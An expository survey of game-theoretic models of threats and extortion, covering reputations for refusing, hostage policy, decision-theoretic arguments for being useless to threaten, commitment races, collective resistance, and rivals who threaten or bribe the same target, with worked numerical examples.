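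Suppose a threatener gains as much from a payment as he loses from a refusal. He will make a threat only if he thinks the target is at least 50% likely to pay. By Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence), a refusal then at least doubles the probability that the target is the stubborn kind. If that probability starts at one in a thousand, ten doublings would take it above 1, which is impossible, so at most ten threateners will make a threat to a target that keeps refusing, however many are waiting. Kreps and Wilson find that nobody makes a threat while more than ten threateners are still to come, because they all expect even an ordinary target to refuse. Near the end of the series, an ordinary target may give in, and some threateners will take the risk.

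Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached much the same result by a slightly different route in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They trace Selten's conclusion to the assumption that the target's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can work even if every threatener knows that the target is ordinary, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. The paradox therefore matters much less in practice, because threateners rarely know that much about one another.

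Threateners have reputations too. Milgrom and Roberts show that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it. A gang that collects from two hundred shops would lose a lot by letting one refusal go unpunished, while a shopkeeper who deals only with that gang has much less to gain by holding out. When the two sides are more evenly matched, both may hold out for a long time. Kreps and Wilson also study a pair who meet repeatedly, each unsure how stubborn the other is. In each round, an ordinary player has only a small chance of giving in, so both may lose heavily before one does.

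### When refusal doesn't deter

A reputation for refusing does not protect a target from someone who gains by punishing. Kreps and Wilson allow for a "strong" entrant, who does better by entering the market even if the store is sure to fight him. Sandler and Arce (2003) write in *Terrorism & game theory* that a fanatical group may likewise take hostages even if it believes the government will never negotiate, because a failed mission still brings publicity or martyrdom. Brandt and colleagues found that killing terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings either, which they attribute to the predominance of religious fundamentalist groups.

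The same is true of what Schelling called warnings, such as a creditor's announcement that he will sue for his money. A target that wants to refuse all threats therefore needs to distinguish people who would punish it anyway from people who threaten it only because they expect it to give in.

Refusals also have to become known to deter future threats. In Kreps and Wilson's model, each entrant sees everything that happened earlier. A family that secretly refuses a ransom suffers the full consequences and deters nobody. Paying secretly may attract little new trouble. Even if a refusal becomes known, most of the benefit may go to other families, whom the kidnappers would otherwise have chosen next.

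Governments have tried to solve this by refusing on everyone's behalf. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself never to negotiate with hostage-takers. As Sandler and Arce summarise the answer, the policy works if terrorists believe the pledge, the consequences of refusing are certain, terrorists gain only from concessions, and the government spends enough on security to stop them from seizing hostages. These conditions are hard to meet. When terrorists capture someone important enough, a government may decide that refusing is worse than conceding, and regret its pledge. The Reagan administration traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. Lapan and Sandler propose taking away the government's discretion, for example by a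 constitutional amendment.

### Being useless to threaten

The argument from reputation applies only if the target faces a series of threats. Some decision theorists think a target can be right to refuse even a single threatener it will never meet again, if the threatener chose the target by predicting what it would do.

Suppose a target loses 3 by paying and 10 by refusing a threat. Suppose also that a threatener threatens only those he expects to pay, and his predictions are correct with probability r. A target disposed to pay is threatened with probability r, so it loses 3r on average. A target disposed to refuse is threatened only when he misjudges it, so it loses 10(1 − r) on average. The refuser does better if r is above 10/13, or about 77%. If he is right 90% of the time, a payer loses 2.7 on average and a refuser loses 1.

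But a refuser who does receive a threat could save 7 by giving in. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, recommends giving in at that point, since refusing can't undo the prediction. Updateless decision theory recommends refusing, because that policy would have looked best before the target learned whether anyone would threaten it. Defenders of the causal theory can agree that it would be good to be an agent who refuses, and that anyone who can become one should do so in advance. They deny that this makes the refusal itself rational once the threat has come. Their opponents reply that a theory is flawed if it advises people to become agents who disobey it.

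For human targets, it matters more whether the threatener can predict them at all. A kidnapper who knows only his victim's nationality can't respond to the victim's private resolve to refuse. If he goes by how often that country has paid ransoms, the country's policy affects whom he takes, and an individual's disposition hardly matters.

### Commitment races

A threatener can also bind himself to punish refusal, whatever he later learns about the target. A target that finds out in time then has reason to give in, so each side wants to bind itself before the other does. Kokotajlo (2019) named this problem in *The "Commitment Races" problem* and argued that it could end in disaster, because both sides may bind themselves without knowing about each other and then have to carry out what they promised. He was worried mainly about AI systems able to rewrite themselves, but the argument does not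 require the parties to be machines.

"First" refers to what each side knows when it commits itself, which may differ from the order of events. A target that swore last year never to pay gains nothing if the threatener commits himself today without having heard about it. Suppose that a threatener who hears in time gives up. A target that has bound itself then loses nothing if he hears in time and 10 if he doesn't, while a flexible target pays and loses 3. The target therefore gains by binding itself only if he is more than 70% likely to hear in time. The threatener gains 3 from a flexible target and loses perhaps 1 by punishing one that has bound itself. If he has heard nothing, he should commit himself unless he thinks it more than 75% likely that the target has already done so. If the target is 80% confident that the threatener will hear in time, and the threatener thinks there is a 50%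 chance that the target is bound, both will commit themselves. Both decisions are reasonable given those estimates, but if the threatener doesn't hear in time, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 1.

Agents that hurry also make worse commitments. Kokotajlo describes two agents that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet, each regards the other's reasonable request as an attack, and they fight. Both would have benefited from thinking longer, but each feared that the other would commit first.

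The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that such races arise only among agents who respond foolishly to commitments. If nobody gives in to an agent merely because it has committed itself, committing first brings no advantage. His suggested response allows the target to accept some unfair demands. Suppose a man and a woman have 10 to divide, and he demands 8 when she considers 5 fair. She can accept with a probability just under 5/8, so that he expects slightly less than 5 and would have done better to ask for 5. If he instead asks for 5.5 because he sincerely believes it is fair, she accepts about 91% of the time, so a small disagreement only occasionally prevents a deal. When the demand is plain extortion, the fair payment is zero and she never pays.

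This removes the gain from committing first, but it can't protect her from someone who has already committed because he expected her to give in. Kokotajlo accepts that sensible agents would probably handle these cases well, but doubts that all real agents will be sensible. Yudkowsky has said that he has no derivation of the rule from first principles. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) argued that an agent could escape the other's influence by not simulating it until after committing itself. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposal might keep a small clash between commitments from escalating. So the case for being useless to threaten is strongest when threateners can see the target's disposition before they commit, and much weaker when they can't.

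### Refusing together

A target too weak to refuse alone may be able to refuse with others. Schelling's gunman with six bullets can hold up twenty people because none of them wants to go first. In *First They Came for the Others*, Che, Huang and Lim (2026) study another obstacle to joint refusal: people may not know whether the threatener will come for them.

In their model, an attacker may attack one victim and then another. Everyone knows that the first victim is more valuable to him, but only he knows how much he would gain from each. If he attacks, the first victim surrenders or fights, and if she fights, the second victim decides whether to join her. Suppose a victim loses 10 if she is conquered and another 4 if she fights, and the attacker beats a lone victim 80% of the time and a pair 20% of the time. A victim who fights alone then expects to lose 0.8 × 10 + 4 = 12, which is more than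 the 10 she would lose by surrendering. If the two fight together, each expects to lose 0.2 × 10 + 4 = 6.

If the second victim knew that she was next, she would join, and the first victim, expecting help, would fight. When she is unsure, she compares a certain 6 with a chance of losing 10, and stays out if she thinks the probability that she is next is no more than 60%. In general, she stays out when

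Pr(she is next, given the first attack) ≤ (p₂ℓ + d)/ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss from conquest, d the cost of fighting and p₂ the chance that the attacker beats the pair. The first victim foresees this and surrenders.

In the model, what an attack on one victim suggests to the other depends, surprisingly, on how much the attacker loses in soldiers or reputation by attacking. If he loses little, the attack suggests that he would find the second victim worth attacking too. If he loses a lot, he probably had some special reason to want the first victim, and the second can tell herself that the quarrel has nothing to do with her. The figures below follow from Che and colleagues' formulas when the attacker's two possible gains are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. They assume that the victims fail to unite whenever failing to unite is an equilibrium.

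| Cost of each attack | Chance that the second victim is next, if the first surrenders | Second victim's choice | Chance of a first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | joins | 50% |
| 0.15 | 74% | joins | 12.5% |
| 0.20 | 67% | joins | 0% |
| 0.30 | 54% | stays out | 91% |
| 0.40 | 43% | stays out | 84% |

At first, raising the cost of attacking deters attacks on a united pair. Once the cost passes 0.25, the victims can fail to resist together, and attacks become far more likely than they were at low costs. United resistance also remains an equilibrium above 0.25 in this example. If the victims expect each other to resist, they will, and no attack comes. The jump in attacks therefore depends on an assumption about which equilibrium people play. Che and colleagues also examine equilibria in which the victims' response is uncertain. They find the same jump at 0.25, but fewer attacks at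 higher costs than the table shows.

The second victim is more willing to join the first if she believes that they share the same fate. She learns more from an attack on the first victim if the attacker's gains from the two victims tend to rise and fall together. The first victim can help persuade her by publicising signs of a wider campaign, while the attacker has reason to emphasise a grievance that applies only to the first victim. Hitler, for example, presented his claim to the Sudetenland as being about the ethnic Germans who lived there. The Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi removed his opponents slice by slice, a method he called "salami tactics", and those who remained could hope that he would stop.

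A defence treaty can work without changing anyone's beliefs. If the second victim faces a penalty for failing to help, she joins once it exceeds what she would save by staying out. When attacks cost 0.40, she expects to lose 4.3 by staying out and 6 by joining, so a penalty above 1.7 is enough.

Treaties with the attacker have the opposite effect. When an attack costs 0.20, the victims stand together and nobody attacks. If the second victim then signs a non-aggression pact that raises the cost of attacking her to 0.30, the chance that she is next falls from 67% to 51%, low enough that she no longer helps the first victim. The attacker now attacks the first victim 96% of the time and goes on to attack the second 49% of the time. A third party's promise of protection can also divide the victims, since someone who expects allies to defend her later has less reason to fight now.

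Che and colleagues use their historical cases as illustrations, and other explanations fit many of them. They acknowledge that Britain may have conceded at Munich largely to gain time to rearm. Their mechanism also applies only when targets are unsure of the threatener's plans. If one gang collects from every shop on a street, the shopkeepers already know they are all targets. If they don't refuse together, it is more likely because each would rather let the others take the risk, or because nobody wants to refuse first.

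## How severe do threats become when rivals compete for one target?

If one army in a civil war raises its threatened punishment from 30 to 90, its rival can raise its own threat in reply. Making threats takes little effort, but the burden of carrying them out discourages both armies from threatening the worst they can do. When their demands conflict, the target has to defy at least one of them, and that army then has to decide whether to carry out its threat.

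Dutta, Levine and Modica (2018), in *Damned If You Do and Damned If You Don’t*, work out how severe two such rivals' threats will be. The figures below follow their February 2018 draft, and the version published later that year in the *Journal of Economic Theory* has the same main conclusions.

### The two-masters model

Suppose two groups want a town councillor to vote in opposite ways. He can vote either way or stay at home. He loses 1 if he votes and nothing if he stays at home. The first group gains 10 if he votes its way, and the second gains 6 if he votes its way, so the first is the stronger rival. Otherwise, a group gains nothing.

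Neither group sees how the councillor voted. Each has an informant who reports whether he seems to have obeyed that group, but who can't tell whether a disobedient councillor stayed at home or voted for the other side. An informant reports disobedience with probability p = 0.75 if the councillor disobeyed (the detection probability) and q = 0.25 if he obeyed (the false-alarm probability).

Each group chooses how much effort to spend on punishing the councillor if its informant accuses him. An intensity λ converts this effort into his loss. With λ = 1, a group that spends 5 on punishment causes him a loss of 5. The groups choose their efforts at the same time and are committed to them. The councillor sees both threats and then decides what to do.

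A threat must reach a minimum size to have any effect. Obeying a group that threatens a punishment of φ costs the councillor 1 + 0.25φ, and disobeying it costs him 0.75φ, so he would rather stay at home than obey unless φ is at least 2. The same rule applies to a single threatener, where the compliance cost can be no more than (p − q) times the punishment. The other group's threat doesn't affect this comparison, because he disobeys that group whether he obeys the first or stays at home. If at least one threat reaches 2, he obeys whichever group threatens more.

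There is also a most that each group is willing to threaten. A group that he obeys still punishes him a quarter of the time, by mistake, so winning with an effort of φ costs it 0.25φ on average. The stronger group would therefore go no higher than 10/0.25 = 40, and the weaker no higher than 6/0.25 = 24. (A group may also be unable to punish beyond some limit, but suppose for now that these limits are too high to matter.)

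Dutta and colleagues find exactly one equilibrium, and its form depends on how the minimum useful effort compares with these two maximums. With the same two groups, all three of their cases can arise as the informants become better at detecting disobedience:

| Chance of detecting disobedience | Minimum useful effort | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 50 | Neither group threatens, and the councillor stays at home |
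| 28% | 33 | Only the stronger group threatens, at the minimum, and he obeys it |
| 75% | 2 | Both groups compete |

When detection is only slightly more likely than a false alarm, threats barely influence the target, and a threat large enough to work would harm the groups too much through mistaken punishments.

### An auction in which losers also pay

The third case works like an all-pay auction, in which all bidders pay their bids but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Lobbying contests and patent races are often modelled this way. Here the bids are threats and the prize is the target's vote. The loser has to carry out its threat more often than the winner does, punishing the target 75% of the time compared with 25% for the winner.

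No pair of fixed threats can be an equilibrium, so each group has to be unpredictable. If the weaker group always kept quiet, the stronger would threaten only the minimum of 2. The weaker could then win by threatening 2.1, and the two would keep raising their threats in turn up to 24. At that point the weaker would give up, and the stronger could return to 2.

Four steps lead to the equilibrium. First, neither group chooses an effort between 0 and 2, since it would lose anyway and sometimes have to punish. Second, the weaker group never goes above 24, so the stronger has no reason to exceed 24 either. Third, there can be no range between 2 and 24 that both groups avoid, because a group whose effort was just above that range could save money by lowering it to the bottom of the range. Fourth, the stronger group can always secure the vote by going just above 24, which leaves it 10 − 0.25 × 24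 = 4. The weaker group has no such option, and competition reduces its expected gain to 0.

A group will randomise only among efforts that give it the same expected gain. Let F_S(φ) be the chance that the stronger group's effort is φ or less. If the weaker group chooses φ, it wins with probability F_S(φ), gaining 6 − 0.25φ, and otherwise loses 0.75φ. Its expected gain has to be 0, so

F_S(φ)(6 − 0.25φ) − (1 − F_S(φ)) × 0.75φ = 0, which gives F_S(φ) = 0.75φ/(6 + 0.5φ).

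The stronger group's expected gain has to be 4, and the same calculation gives the distribution of the weaker group's effort:

F_W(φ) = (4 + 0.75φ)/(10 + 0.5φ).

Both formulas equal 1 at an effort of 24, as they should. At an effort of 2, F_W is 5.5/11, so the weaker group stays out 50% of the time. F_S is 1.5/7, so the stronger group makes only the minimum effort about 21% of the time. As a check, a stronger group that makes the minimum effort of 2 wins whenever the weaker group stays out, and earns 0.5 × 9.5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 4 on average.

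The formula printed in the draft counts a losing group's full effort against it, even though, according to the draft, the group bears that loss only when its informant accuses the target. Using the printed formula would change the 50% to 52% and the 21% to 27%, but would not change the minimum and maximum efforts or the two groups' gains.

The councillor obeys the stronger group about 68% of the time and the weaker group the other 32%, when it happens to threaten more. The weaker group still gains nothing on average, because it loses as much from carrying out punishments as it gains from winning.

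Of the three parties, the target suffers most from the competition. Facing only the stronger group, he would obey a threat of 2 and lose 1.5 on average, counting the vote and the occasional mistaken punishment. With two groups, the stronger threatens 8.0 on average and the weaker 5.2. His expected loss rises to 5.7, even though each group could have got as much from him with a threat of 2.

### Closely matched rivals

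Dutta and colleagues prove that rivals make more severe threats the more similar they are. In the table, the stronger group's gain stays at 10 while the weaker group's varies.

| Weaker group's gain from the vote | Weaker group stays out | Stronger group's average threat | Weaker group's average threat | Councillor's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 0.5 | always | 2.0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 77% | 4.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
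| 6 | 50% | 8.0 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 9 | 23% | 11.8 | 10.7 | 9.5 |

When two groups make conflicting demands, the target becomes worse off as the second threatener becomes more serious, so the target can't rely on the second to keep the first in check. The groups also do worse, because the stronger one keeps only the difference between its gain and its rival's. That difference falls from 7 in the second row to 1 in the last.

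These results depend on each group committing to its threat without seeing the other's. If the weaker group had to announce first, the stronger could exceed any threat the weaker was willing to make, so the weaker would make none. The stronger would then threaten only 2, and the councillor's expected loss would be 1.5. If the stronger had to announce first, it would threaten 24, enough to keep its rival out, and his expected loss would be 7. The results also require him to believe that the losing group will carry out its threat.

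### What noise and cost contribute

False alarms limit how severe threats become in this model. If the informants never accused an obedient councillor, a winning group would never have to punish anyone, so it could make its threat harsher with no drawback. Threats would then be limited only by how much harm each group could inflict. Dutta and colleagues assume that the stronger group also has the higher limit, so it could always threaten more than its rival, and the weaker group would never win.

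The harshness of threats is a poor guide to how much people suffer from them. Making false alarms rarer without eliminating them raises the threats but changes the punishment the councillor actually suffers very little. If false alarms fall from 25% to 5%, the highest threat rises from 24 to 120 and the stronger group's average threat roughly doubles, to about 16. But with an intensity of 1, the groups lose as much from punishing the councillor as he does, and their loss equals what the vote was worth to the winner minus the 4 that the stronger group keeps. That is at most 6, however reliable the informants are.

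If the groups lost nothing by punishing, each could threaten the harshest punishment it was able to inflict, and the group able to inflict more would always win. The winner would still sometimes punish the councillor by mistake, and the loser would punish the councillor for disobeying it.

Violence often harms the victim far more than it burdens the attacker. Suppose λ is 10, so that an effort of 1 inflicts a loss of 10. A lone threatener needs only enough punishment to make the target obey, so it would cut its effort to a tenth and still inflict a loss of 1.5. Two rivals each try to outdo the other, so they exert almost as much effort as before, and the target's expected loss rises from 5.7 to about 48.

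### Threats or rewards

The groups could instead promise him rewards, paid when an informant reports that he obeyed. The minimum useful reward is again 2, but a winning group now pays 75% of the time, so the weaker group offers at most 6/0.75 = 8. The groups' expected gains are the same as before, 4 and 0. After subtracting the cost of voting, the councillor ends up about 4 better off, whereas threats left him 5.7 worse off.

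In other circumstances, the stronger group does better with threats. Dutta and colleagues show that it never prefers rewards when false alarms happen less than half the time. A group that expects to win would rather pay when the target disobeys, as with a threat, than when it obeys, as with a reward. For example, if the weaker group has dropped out, the stronger can win with a threat of 2, at an average cost of 0.5, or with a reward of 2, at an average cost of 1.5.

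The stronger group's advantage from using threats instead of rewards can be larger when the weaker group is limited in what it can inflict. Suppose the weaker group can't threaten or offer more than 8. The stronger group can win for certain by threatening slightly more than 8, which costs it about 2 and leaves it a net gain of about 8. With rewards, beating an offer of 8 costs it about 6 and leaves it about 4. The weaker group has no preference between threats and rewards, because it expects to gain 0 whenever it competes with either.

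Dutta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why social groups so often shun or attack people, while employers, who have less freedom to punish, mostly pay them. Their argument assumes, though, that the target is already within reach. Fewer people may want to deal with a group that punishes them.

### Silver or lead

Threateners often combine bribes and threats. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) is named after the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges and other officials between a bribe ("silver") and a bullet ("lead"). Its model has only one group, so it shows how a threatener mixes bribes and threats when it has no rival.

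The group asks an official for a corrupt favour that would cost him c, because of his conscience or the risk of being caught. It offers a bribe b if he agrees and threatens a punishment P if he refuses. He agrees if

b + P ≥ c.

Some officials can't agree to the group's demands, perhaps because a superior is watching or because they are incorruptible, and the group can't tell which officials these are. The group has to punish them when they refuse, which gives it a reason to avoid large threats.

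Suppose the favour would cost the official 10, 80% of officials are able to agree, a bribe of size b costs the group b, and a punishment of size P costs it P²/4. The group's expected spending is 0.8b + 0.2 × P²/4, and the cheapest combination that adds up to 10 is a bribe of 2 and a threatened punishment of 8. The bribe costs 1.6 on average and the punishment 3.2, so the group will make the offer if the favour is worth at least 6 to it. With bribes alone, the favour would have to be worth at least 10. Being able to threaten makes corruption worthwhile in more cases and makes the bribes smaller.

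The official loses 8 whether he agrees or refuses. If he agrees, he gets 2 and bears a cost of 10, and if he refuses, he suffers a punishment of 8. He would have been better off if the group had never approached him, even though taking the money might make him look like a willing partner in corruption.

Dal Bó and colleagues use a campaign by the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army, to show how little force a threatener may need. In June 2002, the FARC demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign. Two months later, it had obtained 222 resignations, and two mayors had been killed. Officials elsewhere more often face lawsuits or smear campaigns, which can serve the same purpose.

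In both models, threateners punish people even though everyone acts sensibly. A lone group punishes officials who could not give it what it wanted, while rivals punish some people by mistake and others because nobody can obey both rivals. A lone group also applies no more pressure than what the official would lose by agreeing. Neither paper works out what happens when two rivals can each mix bribes with threats, but the results for threats and for rewards suggest that a second group would push the total pressure well above that loss, and that the official would gain or lose from the contest depending on whether bribes or threats were cheaper.

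### Avoiding the contest

People can sometimes avoid threats by staying away from those who make them. In the model of Dal Bó and colleagues, capable people earn more in private jobs and take public office only if it pays at least as well. A threat that leaves officials worse off by 8 affects recruitment as much as a salary cut of 8, so the best candidates stay out. When bribery becomes cheaper, groups that previously found influence too expensive begin to use both bribes and threats, which can also drive these candidates away.

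Dutta and colleagues let the target decide in advance whether to join one group, both or neither. Only a group he has joined can punish or reward him. Joining brings some benefit, such as company or business contacts, and the stronger group offers at least as much of it as the weaker one. If the groups use rewards, he joins both.

With threats, he would lose 1.5 by joining one of the two groups in the first example and 5.7 by joining both, before counting the benefits of membership. Joining a second group is therefore worthwhile only if its benefit is more than about 4.2. He joins both groups if each offers a benefit of 5, only one if each offers 3, and neither if each offers 1.

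If the weaker group can do no worse than take away its own benefits, he always joins both. Suppose membership of the weaker group is worth 3 to him, so the most it can take away is 3. The stronger group then has no reason to threaten much more than 3. Dutta and colleagues' argument implies that his expected punishment from both groups together is at most a quarter of 3, or 0.75. At the other extreme, if λ is 10, he loses about 48 by joining both, so he would need an enormous benefit from the second membership to do it.

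They predict that clubs and congregations will share many members even when competing for people's time, and that violent gangs will share few. They don't test this prediction, and gangs might share few members for other reasons. For example, a gang may refuse anyone who could be working for its enemies.

In one odd case, he joins only the weaker group even though it offers him less. Suppose the weaker group gains only 0.4 from his vote, too little to make threats worthwhile. Membership is worth 1.2 to him in the stronger group and 1 in the weaker. If he joins the stronger group, it will threaten him into voting, which lowers his payoff by 1.5. He therefore ends up with −0.3 if he joins only the stronger group, 0.7 if he joins both, and 1 if he joins only the weaker.

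The stronger group may regret this. If it gained from having him as a member, even one who stayed at home, it would like to promise not to threaten him, but it would want to break that promise once he had joined. Schelling's kidnapper has the same difficulty.

### When compromise survives

The model so far assumes that each group regards staying at home as just as bad as a vote for its rival. Dutta and colleagues also consider a compromise that each group prefers to the target siding with its rival. In a civil war, for example, an army would usually rather have a villager stay neutral than help its enemy. To keep the calculation simple, they assume that none of the three choices is in itself bad for the target.

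Whether he takes the middle course depends on how often the informants would accuse him for it. Suppose both groups threaten a punishment of 10. If he obeys either one, his expected punishment is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 10 = 10. If each informant accuses him 60% of the time when he compromises, his expected punishment is 12, so he takes a side. If each accuses him only 35% of the time, it falls to 7, so he compromises. At 35%, he compromises as long as neither threat is more than four times the other.

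The target never chooses compromise in equilibrium if its probability of bringing an accusation is above the midpoint between the false-alarm and detection probabilities, which here is 50%. This holds however much both groups would like him to compromise. If the probability is below the midpoint, he compromises at least some of the time. He does so nearly always as compromise becomes almost as safe as obedience, provided that compromise is worth more to the two groups together than victory is to the stronger one. Armies that want neutral villages therefore need some way to tell neutral villagers from those helping the enemy.

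Even accurate information may not be enough. Dutta and colleagues give an example with rewards in which each group can recognise a compromise and pay for it separately, and mistakes are rare enough to ignore. The first group gains 17 from its favourite outcome and 11 from the compromise, while the second gains 12 from its favourite and 7 from the compromise. The compromise is best for them jointly because it gives them a combined 18.

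In one equilibrium, each group offers 11 for its favourite outcome, and for the compromise the first group offers 5 and the second offers 6. The target would receive 11 whatever it chose, and it chooses the compromise, which leaves the groups with net gains of 6 and 1. In another equilibrium, each group offers a reward only for its own favourite outcome. The first group gets its favourite by paying 12, for a net gain of 5, and the second group gains nothing. Both groups would prefer the compromise, but neither can gain by paying for it alone, because it would have to beat the 12 already on offer.

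## How much can rivals extract when they press the same target together?

The councillor in Dutta and colleagues' model could only vote one way, vote the other way or stay at home. A government under pressure from two foreign powers usually has more options. It can change its policy a little or a lot, and it can give one power something on trade and the other something on defence. In *Competing Powers*, Madsen and Prat (2026) work out which outcomes are possible for such a target.

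Each threatener in the model announces a punishment schedule, which sets a punishment for every policy the target might choose, up to the limit of the threatener's punishment power. The target sees both schedules and picks a policy. The threateners see its choice and are committed to their schedules, so they never punish by mistake. A schedule can do more than back up a single demand. For example, a threatener can use it to punish the target for giving too much to the rival.

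Suppose a small state faces a stronger power, S, and a weaker one, W, with punishment powers of 3 and 2. The state's policy is a pair of numbers, the first for trade and the second for defence. The state likes (0, 0) best, and its loss from any other policy is L, the straight-line distance from (0, 0). L is also the size of the concession, so the policy (4, 3) is a concession of size √(4² + 3²) = 5. Each power's gain, g_S or g_W, rises by 1 for every unit that policy moves in the direction that power wants, and falls by 1 for every unit in the opposite direction.

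Acting alone, S could force a concession of 3 and W a concession of 2. A concession larger than 3 requires both threats, so it is a collaborative outcome.

### What each party can insist on

The state can always refuse both powers and suffer both punishments, for a total loss of 5, so it never concedes more than 5 in any equilibrium.

S can secure a gain of 1, the difference between the two powers, whatever W does. Suppose S threatens to inflict 3 unless the state adopts one particular policy, and W has already threatened to punish that policy with 2. If W leaves (0, 0) unpunished, the state loses 3 if it defies S, and 2 plus the size of the concession if it obeys. It will obey as long as the concession is no larger than 1.

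W can't force S to accept a concession in W's favour, but it can limit its own losses. Suppose S has pushed policy 2 units in a direction that W dislikes. W could threaten to inflict a loss of 2 on the state unless it goes back to (0, 0). Even if S punishes (0, 0) with 3, the state prefers to go back, because it would lose 3 by going back and 2 + 2 = 4 by staying.

S can prevent this only by leaving the state a less harmful way to defy W, which must be a policy under which the state loses no more than 1, including any punishment from S. If W overreached, the state would choose this deterrent policy and accept W's punishment, for a total loss of no more than 3. The policy deters W only if W likes it no better than the outcome it is meant to protect, since otherwise W would want to push the state towards it. A policy within 1 unit of (0, 0) can't make W worse off by more than 1, so W never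 loses more than 1 in equilibrium.

A larger concession makes W harder to deter. The state must prefer the equilibrium policy to the deterrent policy, and W can make the deterrent policy worse by at most 2, so the state's loss from the deterrent policy must be at least L − 2 before W's punishment. When L is above 3, this loss is more than 1, which is too much to stop W from demanding a return to (0, 0). W must then be given a gain to keep it from making that demand. Since W could force the state to any policy of size less than L − 3, even against S's full opposition, it must already be gaining at least L − 3.

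The same reasoning applies to S. W's own deterrent policy has to cost the state at least L − 3, which raises what S can secure from 1 to L − 2. For the example, the conditions are:

- if L is at most 3, g_S ≥ 1 and g_W ≥ −1;
- if L is more than 3 and at most 5, g_S ≥ L − 2 and g_W ≥ L − 3.

Any policy that meets these conditions can be an equilibrium. S's minimum rises smoothly as the concession grows, but W's jumps once the concession exceeds 3. S can force a concession of exactly 3 alone, and W may lose up to 1 from it. Any larger concession requires W's threat too, so W must at least break even. At the maximum concession of 5, W must gain at least 2 and S at least 3, which is what each could have forced alone.

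### Opposed, unrelated and shared aims

If S wants the first number to rise and W wants it to fall, W loses whatever S gains. S must gain at least 1 and W can lose at most 1, so the first number has to be exactly 1. A collaborative outcome is impossible because it would require both to gain. The state can settle at (1, 0) and lose 1, whereas S alone would have taken 3.

In Dutta and colleagues' model, by contrast, a second threatener leaves the target worse off. The state does better than the councillor because it can choose an intermediate policy that both powers can observe and neither punishes. A target in a conflict should therefore benefit if it can make a partial concession that both sides can observe.

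Now suppose that S cares only about trade and W only about defence. The policy (4, 3) has a size of 5 and gives S a gain of 4 and W a gain of 3, so it meets the conditions. Each power gets more than it could have forced alone, and the threats behind this can be very simple. S inflicts 3 if the first number is below 4, and W inflicts 2 if the second is below 3. The state compares four options:

| What the state gives | Size of the concession | Punishment | Total loss |
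|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Only what S demands | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Only what W demands | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Both | 5 | 0 | 5 |

For the state, giving in to both powers is no worse than refusing both, and giving in to only one is worse than either of those options. Neither power can get more by changing its schedule, because the state would then do better to refuse.

This depends on how the losses combine. After conceding 4 on trade, the state loses only 1 more by conceding 3 on defence. If the two losses added up, the state would lose 7 by conceding (4, 3), and the largest joint concession would be (3, 2), which is what each rival could have forced separately. Rivals with unrelated aims therefore gain from pressing the target together when making one concession reduces the loss from the other. For instance, a government that has already lost its neutrality has less to lose by hosting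 a base.

If both powers want the first number to rise, they can get (5, 0) by each threatening its full punishment for anything less. Each power gains 5.

Most rivals' aims are neither identical nor directly opposed. We can represent the degree of conflict as the angle between the directions the two powers want, with 0° for shared aims, 90° for unrelated aims and 180° for opposed ones. The same conditions imply that S and W can extract the full 5 at any angle up to about 120°, and can achieve some collaborative outcome at any angle below about 160°. So rivals can disagree about a great deal and still press the target together, and the target can rely on their quarrel for protection only if their aims are almost completely opposed.

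### Coordination failures

More than one policy can be an equilibrium, and the threateners may end up with a poor one. Suppose both powers want the first number in the state's policy to rise, but W threatens to inflict 2 if it goes above 1, and S threatens to inflict 3 for any policy except (1, 0). If S demanded more, the state would also have to bear W's punishment of 2, so S's threat of 3 could still get only 1. W can't get more either, because S would punish the state for it. Both end up with 1, although together they could have had 5 and S alone could have had 3.

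Each power would be threatening to punish the state for giving it more of what it wants, which is hard to imagine. But similar failures are more plausible when a concession can take many forms and each power has publicly committed to a different one.

The threateners can also impose a loss on the target that benefits neither of them. When S and W are opposed on trade and neither cares about defence, the policy (1, 2.8) meets the conditions. The target loses almost 3, and neither threatener is better off than at (1, 0). S punishes any retreat on trade, and W punishes (1, 0) only because that punishment is part of its schedule.

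Madsen and Prat have only partial results for three or more threateners, but part of the argument carries over. If a concession is larger than the other threateners could force without a particular member, that member must gain at least the difference. If three threateners have powers of 3, 2 and 1 and the concession is 6, they must gain at least 3, 2 and 1 respectively. If the concession is 4, the strongest must still gain at least 1, but the other two need not gain anything, since the remaining pair could force 4 if either one of them left.

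Meeting these minimums may not be enough for an equilibrium. With two threateners, each schedule has to restrain only one rival. With three, each pair's combined schedules have to restrain the third threatener, and each schedule belongs to two pairs. A policy that S should leave unpunished to deter W might be one S should punish to deter the third power.

### Threats with payments

With threats alone, the outcome depends on who can do harm and which policies each party prefers, but not on how strongly the threateners prefer them. If W hated S's demand a hundred times more, the same policies would still be equilibria, because W could inflict no more harm than before and would still rank the policies in the same order.

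Madsen and Prat find that if the parties can pay one another without friction, threats settle who pays whom but no longer determine which policy the target chooses. The target chooses the policy with the highest total value to everyone involved, because under any other policy, a deal could make them all better off.

Suppose S and W are again directly opposed, and everyone values a unit of money as much as a unit of policy. Moving policy 1 unit towards S gives S 1 and takes 1 each from W and the state. The three together lose 1, so the state keeps its favourite policy, but it may have to pay to do so. In one equilibrium, S demands 3 in cash and W demands 2, and the state pays both. Neither power can get more, because the state would also lose 5 if it refused both.

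Without payments, the powers' conflicting policy demands limited the state's loss on trade to 1. With payments, their cash demands add up, so the conflict no longer protects the state. The policy is better for the three as a group, but the state is much worse off.

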